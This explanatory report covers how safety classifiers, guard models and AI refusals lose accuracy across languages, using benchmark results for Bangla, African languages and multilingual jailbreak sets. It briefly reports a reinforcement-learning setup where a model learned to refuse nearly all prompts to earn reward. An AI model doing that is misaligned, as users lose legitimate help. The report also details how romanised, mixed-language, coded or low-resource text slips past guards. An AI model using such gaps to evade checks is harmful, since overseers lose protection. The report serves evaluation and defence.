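# Keeping safety classifiers robust as extremist language evolves across languages

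## How safety classifiers and refusals work, and what can change around them

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text for harm. The company that runs it sets a threshold and blocks, removes or sends to a human reviewer any text that scores higher. Social media platforms run safety classifiers on users' posts, and developers of AI chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Chatbot developers also train the AI model itself to decline harmful requests. This behaviour, called refusal, works separately from any classifier.

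Developers train both classifiers and refusals on examples, so both work best on text that resembles those examples. Extremist writing often differs from them, because some of it is in languages with few labelled examples and some uses words that took on an extremist meaning after developers collected their data. How much these gaps matter depends partly on what a company is trying to catch, and people disagree about that.

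### Terrorist content, extremist content and hate speech

In European Union law, terrorist content is material that incites or solicits a terrorist offence, threatens one, invites people to take part in a terrorist group's activities, or teaches weapons or methods for committing an offence. Incitement can be indirect, so praise for a past attack may count if it advocates new ones. The law covers only material available to the public, and it exempts material published for education, journalism, art, research or counter-terrorism. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 officials, platform staff and outside experts for *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), and most of them thought the definition should be clearer. They had the most trouble with glorification, because it depends on what the author intended. FRA notes that the European Court of Human Rights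 considers a statement's content, its context, its potential impact and the position of the person who made it. A classifier that receives only the text has only the content to assess.

Extremist content is a wider category. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* describes extremism as promoting or advancing "an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with certain aims, such as destroying other people's fundamental rights or overturning parliamentary democracy. Most extremist material is legal and falls below the threshold for terrorism, according to the same document. Hate speech usually means speech that attacks or demeans people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, whether or not it serves a political programme. A slur shouted at a neighbour is therefore hate speech but not extremist propaganda, while a bomb manual written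 for a terrorist group may contain no hateful language.

None of these boundaries is settled. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit funded by technology companies, acknowledges in its *FAQs* that there is no universally agreed definition of terrorism. Platforms' rules cover more than the law does and, depending on the company, may include hate speech, harassment, graphic violence and some disinformation. The categories in research datasets differ from both. Most multilingual measurements cover hate speech or harmful prompts in general, so they are only indirect evidence about terrorist or extremist material.

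### One post on a platform

When someone uploads a picture to a large platform, software computes a hash of it, a number that serves as its fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known terrorist material. GIFCT explains that a cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds images that look similar. GIFCT runs a database through which its member companies share such hashes. Each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match, but FRA reports that in practice platforms remove matched material automatically.

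Matching does very little for the two lines of text. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database covered about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025. About 329,000 were images, 79,000 were videos, and 200 were texts, all related to PDF documents. A newly written sentence also has no earlier copy to match.

A word list is the simplest tool that can handle new text. Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative that helps companies deal with terrorist use of their services, suggests in *2b. Support through the use of automated tools* (2023) that companies search for known extremist keywords as a preliminary step. Word lists can flag harmless text, such as a news report that names a terrorist organisation, and they miss terms that nobody has added.

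The classifier gives the text a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which the model only makes the prediction, and separate software then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. A platform can therefore use more than one threshold, for example removing posts that score above 0.95 and sending those between 0.7 and 0.95 to human review. FRA's interviewees described roughly this arrangement for terrorist content. Most texts that a model flags go to a person, but some platforms let software remove the clearest cases. During high-risk events, such as large protests, a platform may remove everything the model flags and review it afterwards, which can take 24 hours.

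The reviewer who receives the post is often an outsourced worker with 10 to 20 seconds to decide. Interviewees told FRA that this might be enough for a simple case, but not for one that depends on local context or an unfamiliar dialect. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers keep misjudging posts in some dialect, the next version of the classifier will be trained on their mistakes.

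People now do less of this work. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announced that it was testing more advanced AI enforcement systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. It said the new systems could also follow fast-changing regional code words and slang. Its early results cover scams, adult content and impersonation, but not extremism. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The company reportedly wanted to pass 90% for certain formats by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026).

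There are conflicting accounts of how well Meta's new moderation systems work. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Meta employees complain the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the average over all languages can improve while results in a small language get worse.

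### One request to an AI system

A request to a chatbot can pass through several checks, though not every system has all of them. Guard models are safety classifiers, usually language models themselves, that check what goes into and comes out of an AI system. If a user asks for a recruitment leaflet for an extremist group, a guard model may block the request before it reaches the main AI model. If it doesn't, the main model may refuse. If the main model writes the leaflet, a guard model can still block the answer before the user sees it.

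*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of guard models built for both ends of this process. The standard version receives a safety policy, the conversation and instructions for formatting its reply, and outputs a judgement and a category of harm. Some guard models can apply new rules supplied this way without retraining, an approach known as policy in the prompt. A streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the main model produces it, so the system can cut a harmful answer short.

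Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Text is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. Operators can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The "Unethical Acts" category covers hate speech and extremism along with insults, defamation and several other harms, so a score on that category doesn't separately measure how well the guard detects extremist text.

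Developers can use a guard model to train a model's refusal behaviour, so the two defences are not always independent. The Qwen Team used its guard model, Qwen3Guard, to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In one version of the experiment, the reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The team then tested the model on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. With the model's reasoning mode off, its share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 100%, as judged by WildGuard, another developer's guard model. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, as one would expect when a model can earn the reward by refusing everything.

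A second version of the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals. The model trained with it refused only 5.3% of prompts, and WildGuard still judged 98.1% of its answers safe. A large Qwen model judged only 86.5% safe, so a model's measured safety depends quite a lot on the judge. The experiment also suggests that if a guard misjudges text in some language, a model trained on the guard's scores may learn the same mistakes, and the separate checks will then tend to fail on the same requests.

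### Precision, recall, F1 and average precision

Measuring any of these systems means comparing its decisions with human labels. In this invented example, a classifier has processed 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Really harmful | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would still reach 90%. Precision falls as prevalence, the share of all texts that are harmful, falls.

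F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for the table is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier can't get a good F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only one obvious post (perfect precision, almost no recall).

All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold. With a lower threshold, the classifier flags more texts, so recall rises or stays the same and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises performance over all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, one sorts the texts from highest score to lowest, calculates the precision of the list up to and including each harmful text, and averages the results. If five texts come out in the order harmful, harmful, harmless,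 harmful, harmless, the three precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92.

A low score does not always mean a poor classifier. On ToxicChat, a public set of test prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, the same model did better in strict mode, with 91.4% compared with 76.0% in loose mode. The results reversed because the makers of each dataset had drawn the line between harmful and harmless in different places.

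### Changes in the inputs and changes in the correct label

A deployed classifier stays as it is until someone updates it, while the texts around it change. Write x for a text and y for its correct label, harmful or harmless. Let p(x) be the probability that text x arrives, and let e(x) be the probability that the classifier's decision on that text is wrong. The overall error rate is then a weighted sum over all possible texts:

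error rate = Σ p(x) · e(x)

This sum can grow either because traffic shifts towards texts on which the classifier was always weak, or because the classifier becomes wrong about texts it used to get right.

A classifier that learned the insult "idiots" from its ordinary spelling may miss "1d1ots". The meaning and the correct label are the same, but the input has changed. This is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs (x) changes but the distribution of labels given those inputs (y given x) does not. People who are not extremists also alter their wording. Experts told FRA that some migrants in the EU change words or symbols in their posts for fear that platforms will mistake them for supporters of terrorism. Such altered or substitute wording is called algospeak, whoever uses it.

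A new language changes the inputs much more than a new spelling does. The difficulty is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled examples, however many people speak them. In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) count Vietnamese, Bengali and Farsi as lower-resource, although each has tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. For Tigrinya or Uyghur, the longer texts on the web may be only a few encyclopedia articles or parliamentary records, and some of the other text is poor machine translation.

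Suppose that members of a forum start calling a minority they dislike "pigeons". The sentence "there are too many pigeons in this town" was harmless last year, but on that forum it is now hateful. Because the text is the same, the classifier will give it the same low score as before. The distribution of the label y given the text x has changed, which the machine-learning literature calls concept shift or concept drift. "Pigeons" has become a coded term, which is a word, number, symbol or phrase that has a hateful or extremist meaning for insiders but looks innocent to everyone else.

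Meaning can also differ between places without changing over time. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of *uso*, the Basque word for "dove", which people often use as a homophobic insult. A model that has learned the English association of doves with peace may miss the insult.

The correct label can change even when word usage stays the same, because the people who write the rules may change them. Meta says its policies change along with its products, social norms and language. Databases of known material have the same problem, and GIFCT lets members withdraw a hash when extremist groups change how they use a piece of content.

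If only the inputs have changed, the old training examples are still correct and developers can add new ones. If the correct label has changed, developers also need to relabel some of the old examples, or the training data will contain contradictory labels. Relabelling is difficult when a common word like "pigeons" gains a coded meaning, because most people who use it still mean the birds. Knowing where a post appeared would help to distinguish the two uses, but a classifier that receives only the text doesn't have that information.

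Coded terms can be invented words, which are new inputs to a classifier, or ordinary words with new meanings. The classifier's training data may contain no useful evidence about an invented word. An ordinary word with a new meaning is harder to notice because the training data contains plenty of evidence about the word, all of it suggesting that it is harmless.

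## Why classifiers lose accuracy in languages with little data

A classifier trained without labelled Hausa examples may still flag some hateful Hausa posts. Most current safety classifiers start from a multilingual language model, which learns from ordinary text in many languages before being trained to recognise harm. If that model represents an English threat and its Hausa translation in similar ways, training on English threats also helps it recognise Hausa ones. Researchers call this use of labelled examples in one language to classify text in another cross-lingual transfer.

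Transfer between languages is often incomplete. Controlled experiments support some of the possible explanations. Others are plausible, but their effects are hard to separate from those of other differences between languages such as English and Twi.

### Words split into many tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary from character sequences that are frequent in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word gets its own token, while a common Amharic word may be split into single letters. A single letter carries little information about meaning because it occurs in thousands of unrelated words. The model has to learn to recognize words from combinations of letters, and its training data contains little Amharic text to learn from.

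*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) shows the English-trained tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splitting one Arabic word into eleven tokens. Newer tokenizers such as Llama 3.1's keep larger pieces of the word together, but a disparity between languages remains. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compares token counts for the same sentences in 111 languages, using the tokenizer of a Qwen3 model. Odia, an Indian language, needed about ten times as many tokens as English. Hindi, which has far more text online than Odia, still needed over four times as many as English, more than many smaller languages that use the Latin alphabet.

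Splitting words into small pieces may itself cause errors. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes an experiment that cut words into smaller and smaller pieces. Accuracy on general tasks mostly fell, and English was among the most stable languages. The gap between languages largely remained when inputs had almost the same number of tokens, so length alone does not explain it. The experiment is weaker evidence about Odia, because it split words in a way that was unfamiliar to the models, whereas models are trained on Odia only in small pieces.

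*TokSuite* (2025) isolates the effect of the tokenizer by comparing 14 models that are otherwise identical. The choice of tokenizer affected how well a model handled ordinary variation in spelling and word form, but on some tests an English-only tokenizer beat multilingual ones with larger vocabularies.

A fairly direct test found that the choice of tokenizer had very little effect on hate speech classification. Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, trained two models from scratch on Wikipedia text in 13 low-resource languages. One model used a single shared tokenizer. The other used a separate tokenizer for each language, with shared entries for words with the same meaning, which cut the average number of tokens per word from 1.89 to 1.57. After further training on AfriHate, a collection of hate speech and abuse in African languages, the models had F1 scores of 69.6 and 69.8,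 a difference well within the variation between training runs. With only 1% of the labelled examples, the scores were 44.7 and 46.7. Reducing the labelled data therefore lowered F1 by more than 20 points, compared with a difference of about two points at most between tokenizers.

Splitting words badly may matter more in some languages than in others. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), researchers who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua say that standard tools, designed mainly for English, do poorly on these languages' more complex word forms. One of the researchers reports a significant improvement in Quechua after switching to a tokenizer based on the language's structure.

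### Weak alignment between languages

A model represents each text as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and a classifier learns a boundary between the vectors of harmful and harmless texts. If the model is well aligned across languages, a sentence and its translation have similar vectors, so a boundary learned in English also works in other languages.

In an invented example, a model represents each text as a vector of two numbers. Harmless English texts average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (3, 1), so the step from harmless to harmful is (2, 0). In Twi, the step is (0.1, 2). Harmful and harmless Twi texts are far apart, but almost all of the distance is in the second number, which a classifier trained on English gives no weight to.

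Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English step survives in other languages:

share retained = (d_English · d_other) / (d_English · d_English)

Here d is the average vector of harmful prompts minus the average vector of harmless ones, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the invented example, the share is 0.2 / 4, or 5%.

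One study tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using machine-translated prompts that native speakers had corrected. In nearly every combination of language and model, less than 10% of the English signal remained, and in several the share was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, although in Mistral the figure for Swahili was −7%. Prompts rewritten with local idioms and settings pointed in almost the same direction as the literal translations, which suggests that unfamiliar cultural references are not the main reason for the loss.

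The results from Oppong and colleagues are good evidence that alignment is weak in these models, but weaker evidence that weak alignment causes classifier errors. They studied the internal signal that chat models associate with refusing a request. They did not measure the accuracy of any guard model or test whether improving alignment improves classification. A guard model trained on several languages might also learn a separate boundary for each.

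### Romanised, mixed-language and dialect writing

People often write a language differently from the way it appears in training data. Bangla's roughly 250 million speakers write it online in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) put each of 10,245 prompts into all three forms and kept the label the same. They then ran three guard models on a test portion of the data: Meta's Llama Guard 3; PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages but not Bangla; and IndicGuard, which covers English and ten Indian languages, including Bangla. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts that each guard passed as safe.

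| Guard model | Bangla script | Mixed-language | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |

PolyGuard did almost as well as IndicGuard on Bangla script, presumably through cross-lingual transfer, but both missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the text was romanised. The evaluation in *IndicGuard* (2026) does not show this drop. It reports an average F1 of 87.9% on prompts in the Indian languages and 89.1% in English.

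Kabir and colleagues also trained their own small classifier on one written form of Bangla at a time. When trained only on Bangla script, it had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over four levels of severity) of 87.2% on Bangla script, 76.3% on mixed text and 39.4% on romanised text. When trained only on romanised text, it scored 80.2% on romanised text and 44.7% on Bangla script. When trained on all three forms, it scored at least 84.4% on each. The prompts and labels were the same throughout, so these differences are direct experimental evidence that the written form affects accuracy. However, a translation model produced the romanised versions, and nobody checked them by hand. Real users spell romanised Bangla in many ways, so their posts could be even harder to classify.

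Romanisation doesn't always hurt performance. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) finds that language models gave more consistent judgements on Roman Urdu than on Urdu in its usual Nastaliq script, perhaps because Roman Urdu shares more tokens with English. The paper calls this result only suggestive, as it rests on one dataset per condition, and consistent judgements can still be wrong.

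Classifiers also lose accuracy on text that mixes languages. In tests reported in *PolyGuard* (2025), nearly every safety classifier did considerably worse on a set of harmful prompts that switch between languages than on the English originals. On a second dataset, scores were higher for mixed text than for full translations, but lower than for English. According to *Think Outside the Data*, mixed text can also cause errors in the software that identifies a post's language, which matters if a platform uses that result to choose a tokenizer or classifier.

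Classifiers can misjudge dialects even in English, where data is plentiful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called fewer tweets offensive. Some of the error therefore came from the labels, and more data labelled the same way would not have removed it.

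### Harm categories written for another society

A guard model can lack a category for the harm in a message even when it interprets every word correctly. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that general lists of harms omit country-specific rules and that translated test data loses local expressions and meanings. They built their own categories from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. This shows that local rules can supply different categories, but it doesn't measure how many errors the usual categories cause.

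Kabir and colleagues tested six general-purpose language models on harmful prompts from several sources. One source, BanglaSafe, draws on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, while most of the other harmful prompts come from translated or adapted English datasets. The models gave the correct severity level to only 9.0% of the BanglaSafe prompts in Bangla script, compared with 18.2% to 51.8% on the other harmful sources. However, 88 of the 108 BanglaSafe test prompts are labeled "severe", a label the models seldom used for any prompt, so the low score may reflect difficulty with severity more than with Bangladeshi culture.

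### Guard-model scores on larger languages

PolyGuard-Response is a common test of multilingual guards, in which they classify answers from AI systems in 1,709 conversations. Each conversation appears in 17 languages, mostly through translation. The F1 scores below come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, except those for NVIDIA's guard model Nemotron 3.5, which its developers report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3Guard is in strict mode.

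| Guard model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| PolyGuard | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 78.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 77.2 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 |

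WildGuard's developers trained it on English data, and it loses 30 points in Arabic. Qwen3Guard-8B varies by less than two points. The Qwen Team machine-translated its training examples into 15 additional languages, and Arabic made up 4.7% of the final data. Guard training was probably not the only reason for such even scores, because Gemma 3-4B, the general model that NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 from, scores 66.9 in English and 65.5 in Arabic before any guard training.

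Nemotron 3.5 also did well in two languages outside its 12 training languages. On LinguaSafe, another multilingual test, it had an average F1 of 71.9 in Vietnamese and 72.2 in Russian, compared with 71.3 in English. Qwen3Guard scored higher in all three, with 77.9, 76.6 and 75.9 respectively. So performance can transfer even to a lower-resource language like Vietnamese. None of Nemotron 3.5's training languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa, and Singh and colleagues report no scores for any language from that region.

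Averages can hide large differences in recall between languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.1 for its multilingual guard across the 17 languages of PolyGuard-Response, but the guard missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and only 4.6% in English. Even these figures may overstate how well the guard performs, because its developers used its failures on the benchmark as seeds for new training data.

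How evenly Qwen3Guard scores across languages also depends on the task and the mode. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic and harmless prompts, the 8B model in strict mode scored 92.1 in English, 88.4 in Arabic and an average of 83.9 over 30 smaller or less common test languages. In the more permissive loose mode, it scored 74.8, 43.5 and 43.9.

Sabadin and colleagues found a similar weakness with hate speech that native speakers had written or checked. They tested implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Qwen3Guard-8B, again in loose mode, missed 8.6% of it in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in romanised Hindi. A different threshold would not have helped much in Arabic or romanised Hindi, because the guard scored hateful texts above harmless texts with similar features only 59% and 54% of the time, compared with 84% in English. Guessing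 would give 50%. PolyGuard did no better in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although its developers had trained it on Arabic and Hindi.

A guard that scores 77 on translated chatbot answers in Arabic can miss most of the Arabic hate speech that contains no obvious hateful words. These guards are meant to check requests to chatbots, so moderating hate speech is outside their intended use. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds harm-detection systems, but the tests are public and the pattern is hard to dismiss.

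### UbuntuGuard and African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests guards on languages that the benchmarks above leave out. It starts from questions that 155 experts in six African countries wrote to provoke unsafe answers from AI systems. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and human rights advocates. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

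For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for how an AI assistant should respond in that country. Two other language models then wrote a pair of conversations, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them. A guard has to tell which is which. The researchers translated the policies and conversations into African languages with Google Translate. After filtering, 2,307 test items remained in ten languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

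They tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in three settings: policy and conversation both in English, policy in English and conversation in an African language, and both in the African language. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the guard models.

| Guard model | All English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
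| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Qwen3Guard scores about evenly across larger languages but loses more than half its score when the conversation moves from English to an African language. If half of the conversations break the rules, as intended, its F1 of 30.3 means that it caught only about a fifth of the violations, unless its precision was below the 50% expected from guessing. PolyGuard's scores are steadier, but under the same assumption, a guard that flagged every conversation would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67, which is higher than PolyGuard scored in any setting.

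The English scores help separate the effects of culture and language, because the English conversations also concern African situations and local rules. On these, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard that takes its policy in the prompt, scores 97.3, so local content causes it little difficulty when the conversation is in English and the prompt contains the rules. Its drop to 84.9 outside English therefore probably comes from the language of the conversation or from translation errors. Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which have fixed categories of harm, do badly even in English. This may be because their categories don't match the local rules, although CultureGuard also has fixed categories and does much better.

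Larger models did not reliably score higher. When both texts were in the African language, the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard fell to 52.0, while gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model of the same size, scored 64.6. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training made the larger guard too dependent on English patterns. They did not test this, and the 20B guard scored slightly higher than its general-purpose counterpart (78.3 compared with 75.4). DeepSeek-3.1, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, had the highest score in this setting, 80.6.

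Error rates also differed widely between the African languages. When both texts were in the African language, the error rate was 24% for Swahili, 32% for Zulu, 42% for Luganda and 44% for Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is very uncertain because only 39 test items remained after filtering.

Most of UbuntuGuard's limits come from how the researchers built it. Experts wrote the original questions, but language models wrote the policies and conversations. Four volunteers checked translations, each reviewing 20 items in one language (Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo). The researchers used these checks to set a minimum score on an automatic measure of translation quality, then applied that minimum to all the other languages. The policies were often harder to translate than the conversations. Before filtering, Igbo policies averaged 43 out of 100 and Igbo conversations 92. Poorly translated policies may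 therefore explain part of the drop between the last two columns. Hate speech is only one of the benchmark's five themes, and extremism is not a separate theme, so the scores do not measure detection of extremist material.

Guard models also scored poorly on *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with more native-speaker checking. It covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Shona and Wolof, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. A language model wrote the prompts and Google Translate translated them, but three native speakers from the relevant country labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and reviewers corrected the translations. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1 or lower. Random guessing would give roughly 50, since about half of the prompts are safe. The models that were better at recognising unsafe prompts often had larger gaps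 between English and the African languages, which makes sense because a guard that is close to guessing in English has little accuracy to lose.

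## Why refusals differ from one language to another

An AI model's own refusals can also depend on the language of a request, with or without a guard model. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, refused harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in English. More recent results are mixed, as some models are now least safe in English while others answer most of the harmful requests made in Yoruba or Tajik.

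### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 commercial models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them small or fast versions. The test set, MultiJail, has 315 English prompts covering 18 categories of harm, with translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Each model ran at up to four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million answers in total.

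GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 5 (a clear refusal) down to 1 (step-by-step harmful instructions). The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe, so "safe" includes answers that decline the harmful part of a request and give only general information. Two team members also scored 300 answers, and their judgments of whether an answer was safe matched GPT-5.2's in 93% and 97% of cases. Between 2.3% and 28.1% of answers were unsafe, depending on the configuration.

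A high rate of unsafe answers in Swahili could mean that the model is weak in Swahili, that Swahili is hard for every model, or that a few prompts are badly translated. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the pupils are model configurations and the questions are prompts:

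P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the configuration's general robustness. Higher values mean safer answers.
- δ adjusts that robustness for one language. It is positive if the configuration is safer in that language than θ alone would suggest.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, meaning how strongly it tends to draw unsafe answers.
- γ is the extra difficulty of a language for all prompts and all configurations.
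- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after allowing for everything else.
- α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose α = 1, θ = 0.9, δ = 0, β = −2 and γ = 0.2. If τ is 0, the expression in square brackets is 0.9 − (−1.8) = 2.7, and the chance of a safe answer is about 94%. If τ is 1, the expression falls to 1.7 and the chance drops to about 85%. Unsafe answers become more than twice as common, even though the model is the same and the language is no harder in general.

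The same τ reduces the chance of a safe answer more in a less robust model. The invented θ of 0.9 is close to the average for all 61 configurations. Grok's configurations without reasoning averaged −0.36, and at that θ the same τ would lower the chance of a safe answer from 81% to 61%.

The answers alone don't determine how much of the difficulty belongs to γ and how much to τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all the languages and held their τ close to zero. They also set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, so the values for other languages are relative to English.

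They then repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference. The ranking of the models changed little, but any two reference languages shared, on average, only about 55 of their 100 largest values of τ. A single value of τ is therefore more useful for choosing which prompts to inspect than as a precise measurement.

In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, language alone barely predicted whether an answer would be safe. They scored each predictor by its probability of ranking a random safe answer above a random unsafe one, which is 0.50 for guessing. Language alone scored 0.53, configuration alone 0.70, and the full formula 0.94. Language scored low partly because different models are weak in different languages.

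### Models that were least safe in English

GPT models often followed the 2023 pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese. But English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. These 22 cases are not independent, because a model behaves similarly under its different settings. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

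The difference was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. In configurations without reasoning, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time across all languages, so the differences behind its reversal are probably much smaller.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on part of XSafety, a set of about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. XSafety's prompts were translated with Google Translate, while MultiJail's were reportedly translated by native speakers. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. These 22 included eight GPT configurations, and eight fewer Grok configurations than in the first test. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to Grok or MultiJail, but a model's least safe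 language evidently depends on the prompts used.

Models might seem safer in Bengali or Javanese because they don't understand the request. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had a smaller GPT model flag answers in which Grok had failed to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of the Javanese, Swahili and Bengali answers. Without those answers, the unsafe rate in Javanese rose to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English.

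This rules out obvious confusion as the main cause, but not partial understanding. Under the check's instructions, any refusal counted as a sign that the model had understood, so a model that refused because it recognised one alarming word in a Javanese sentence would have passed.

People wrote all the prompts in English first, so the English versions may also be more effective than the translations. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because they expect translated prompts to be less familiar to a model and unfamiliar prompts to make it less safe. They also point out that every model received the same prompts, so the wording can't easily explain why Grok and GPT showed opposite differences between languages.

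The comparison between Grok and GPT is the stronger argument. An awkward translation can make a request vaguer, and a vague request may be less likely to get detailed instructions, which would make English look worse by comparison. Settling the matter would require comparable prompts written by native speakers of each language. According to Zhang and colleagues, no existing test set fully provides such prompts.

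A third possibility is that developers trained their models towards different balances of helpfulness and safety. On average, GPT and Claude models were less safe in other languages than in English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were safer in other languages. Making a model more permissive mainly through English examples might produce a pattern like Grok's. Zhang and colleagues mention different training goals only as a possibility, and they don't explain what happens inside the models.

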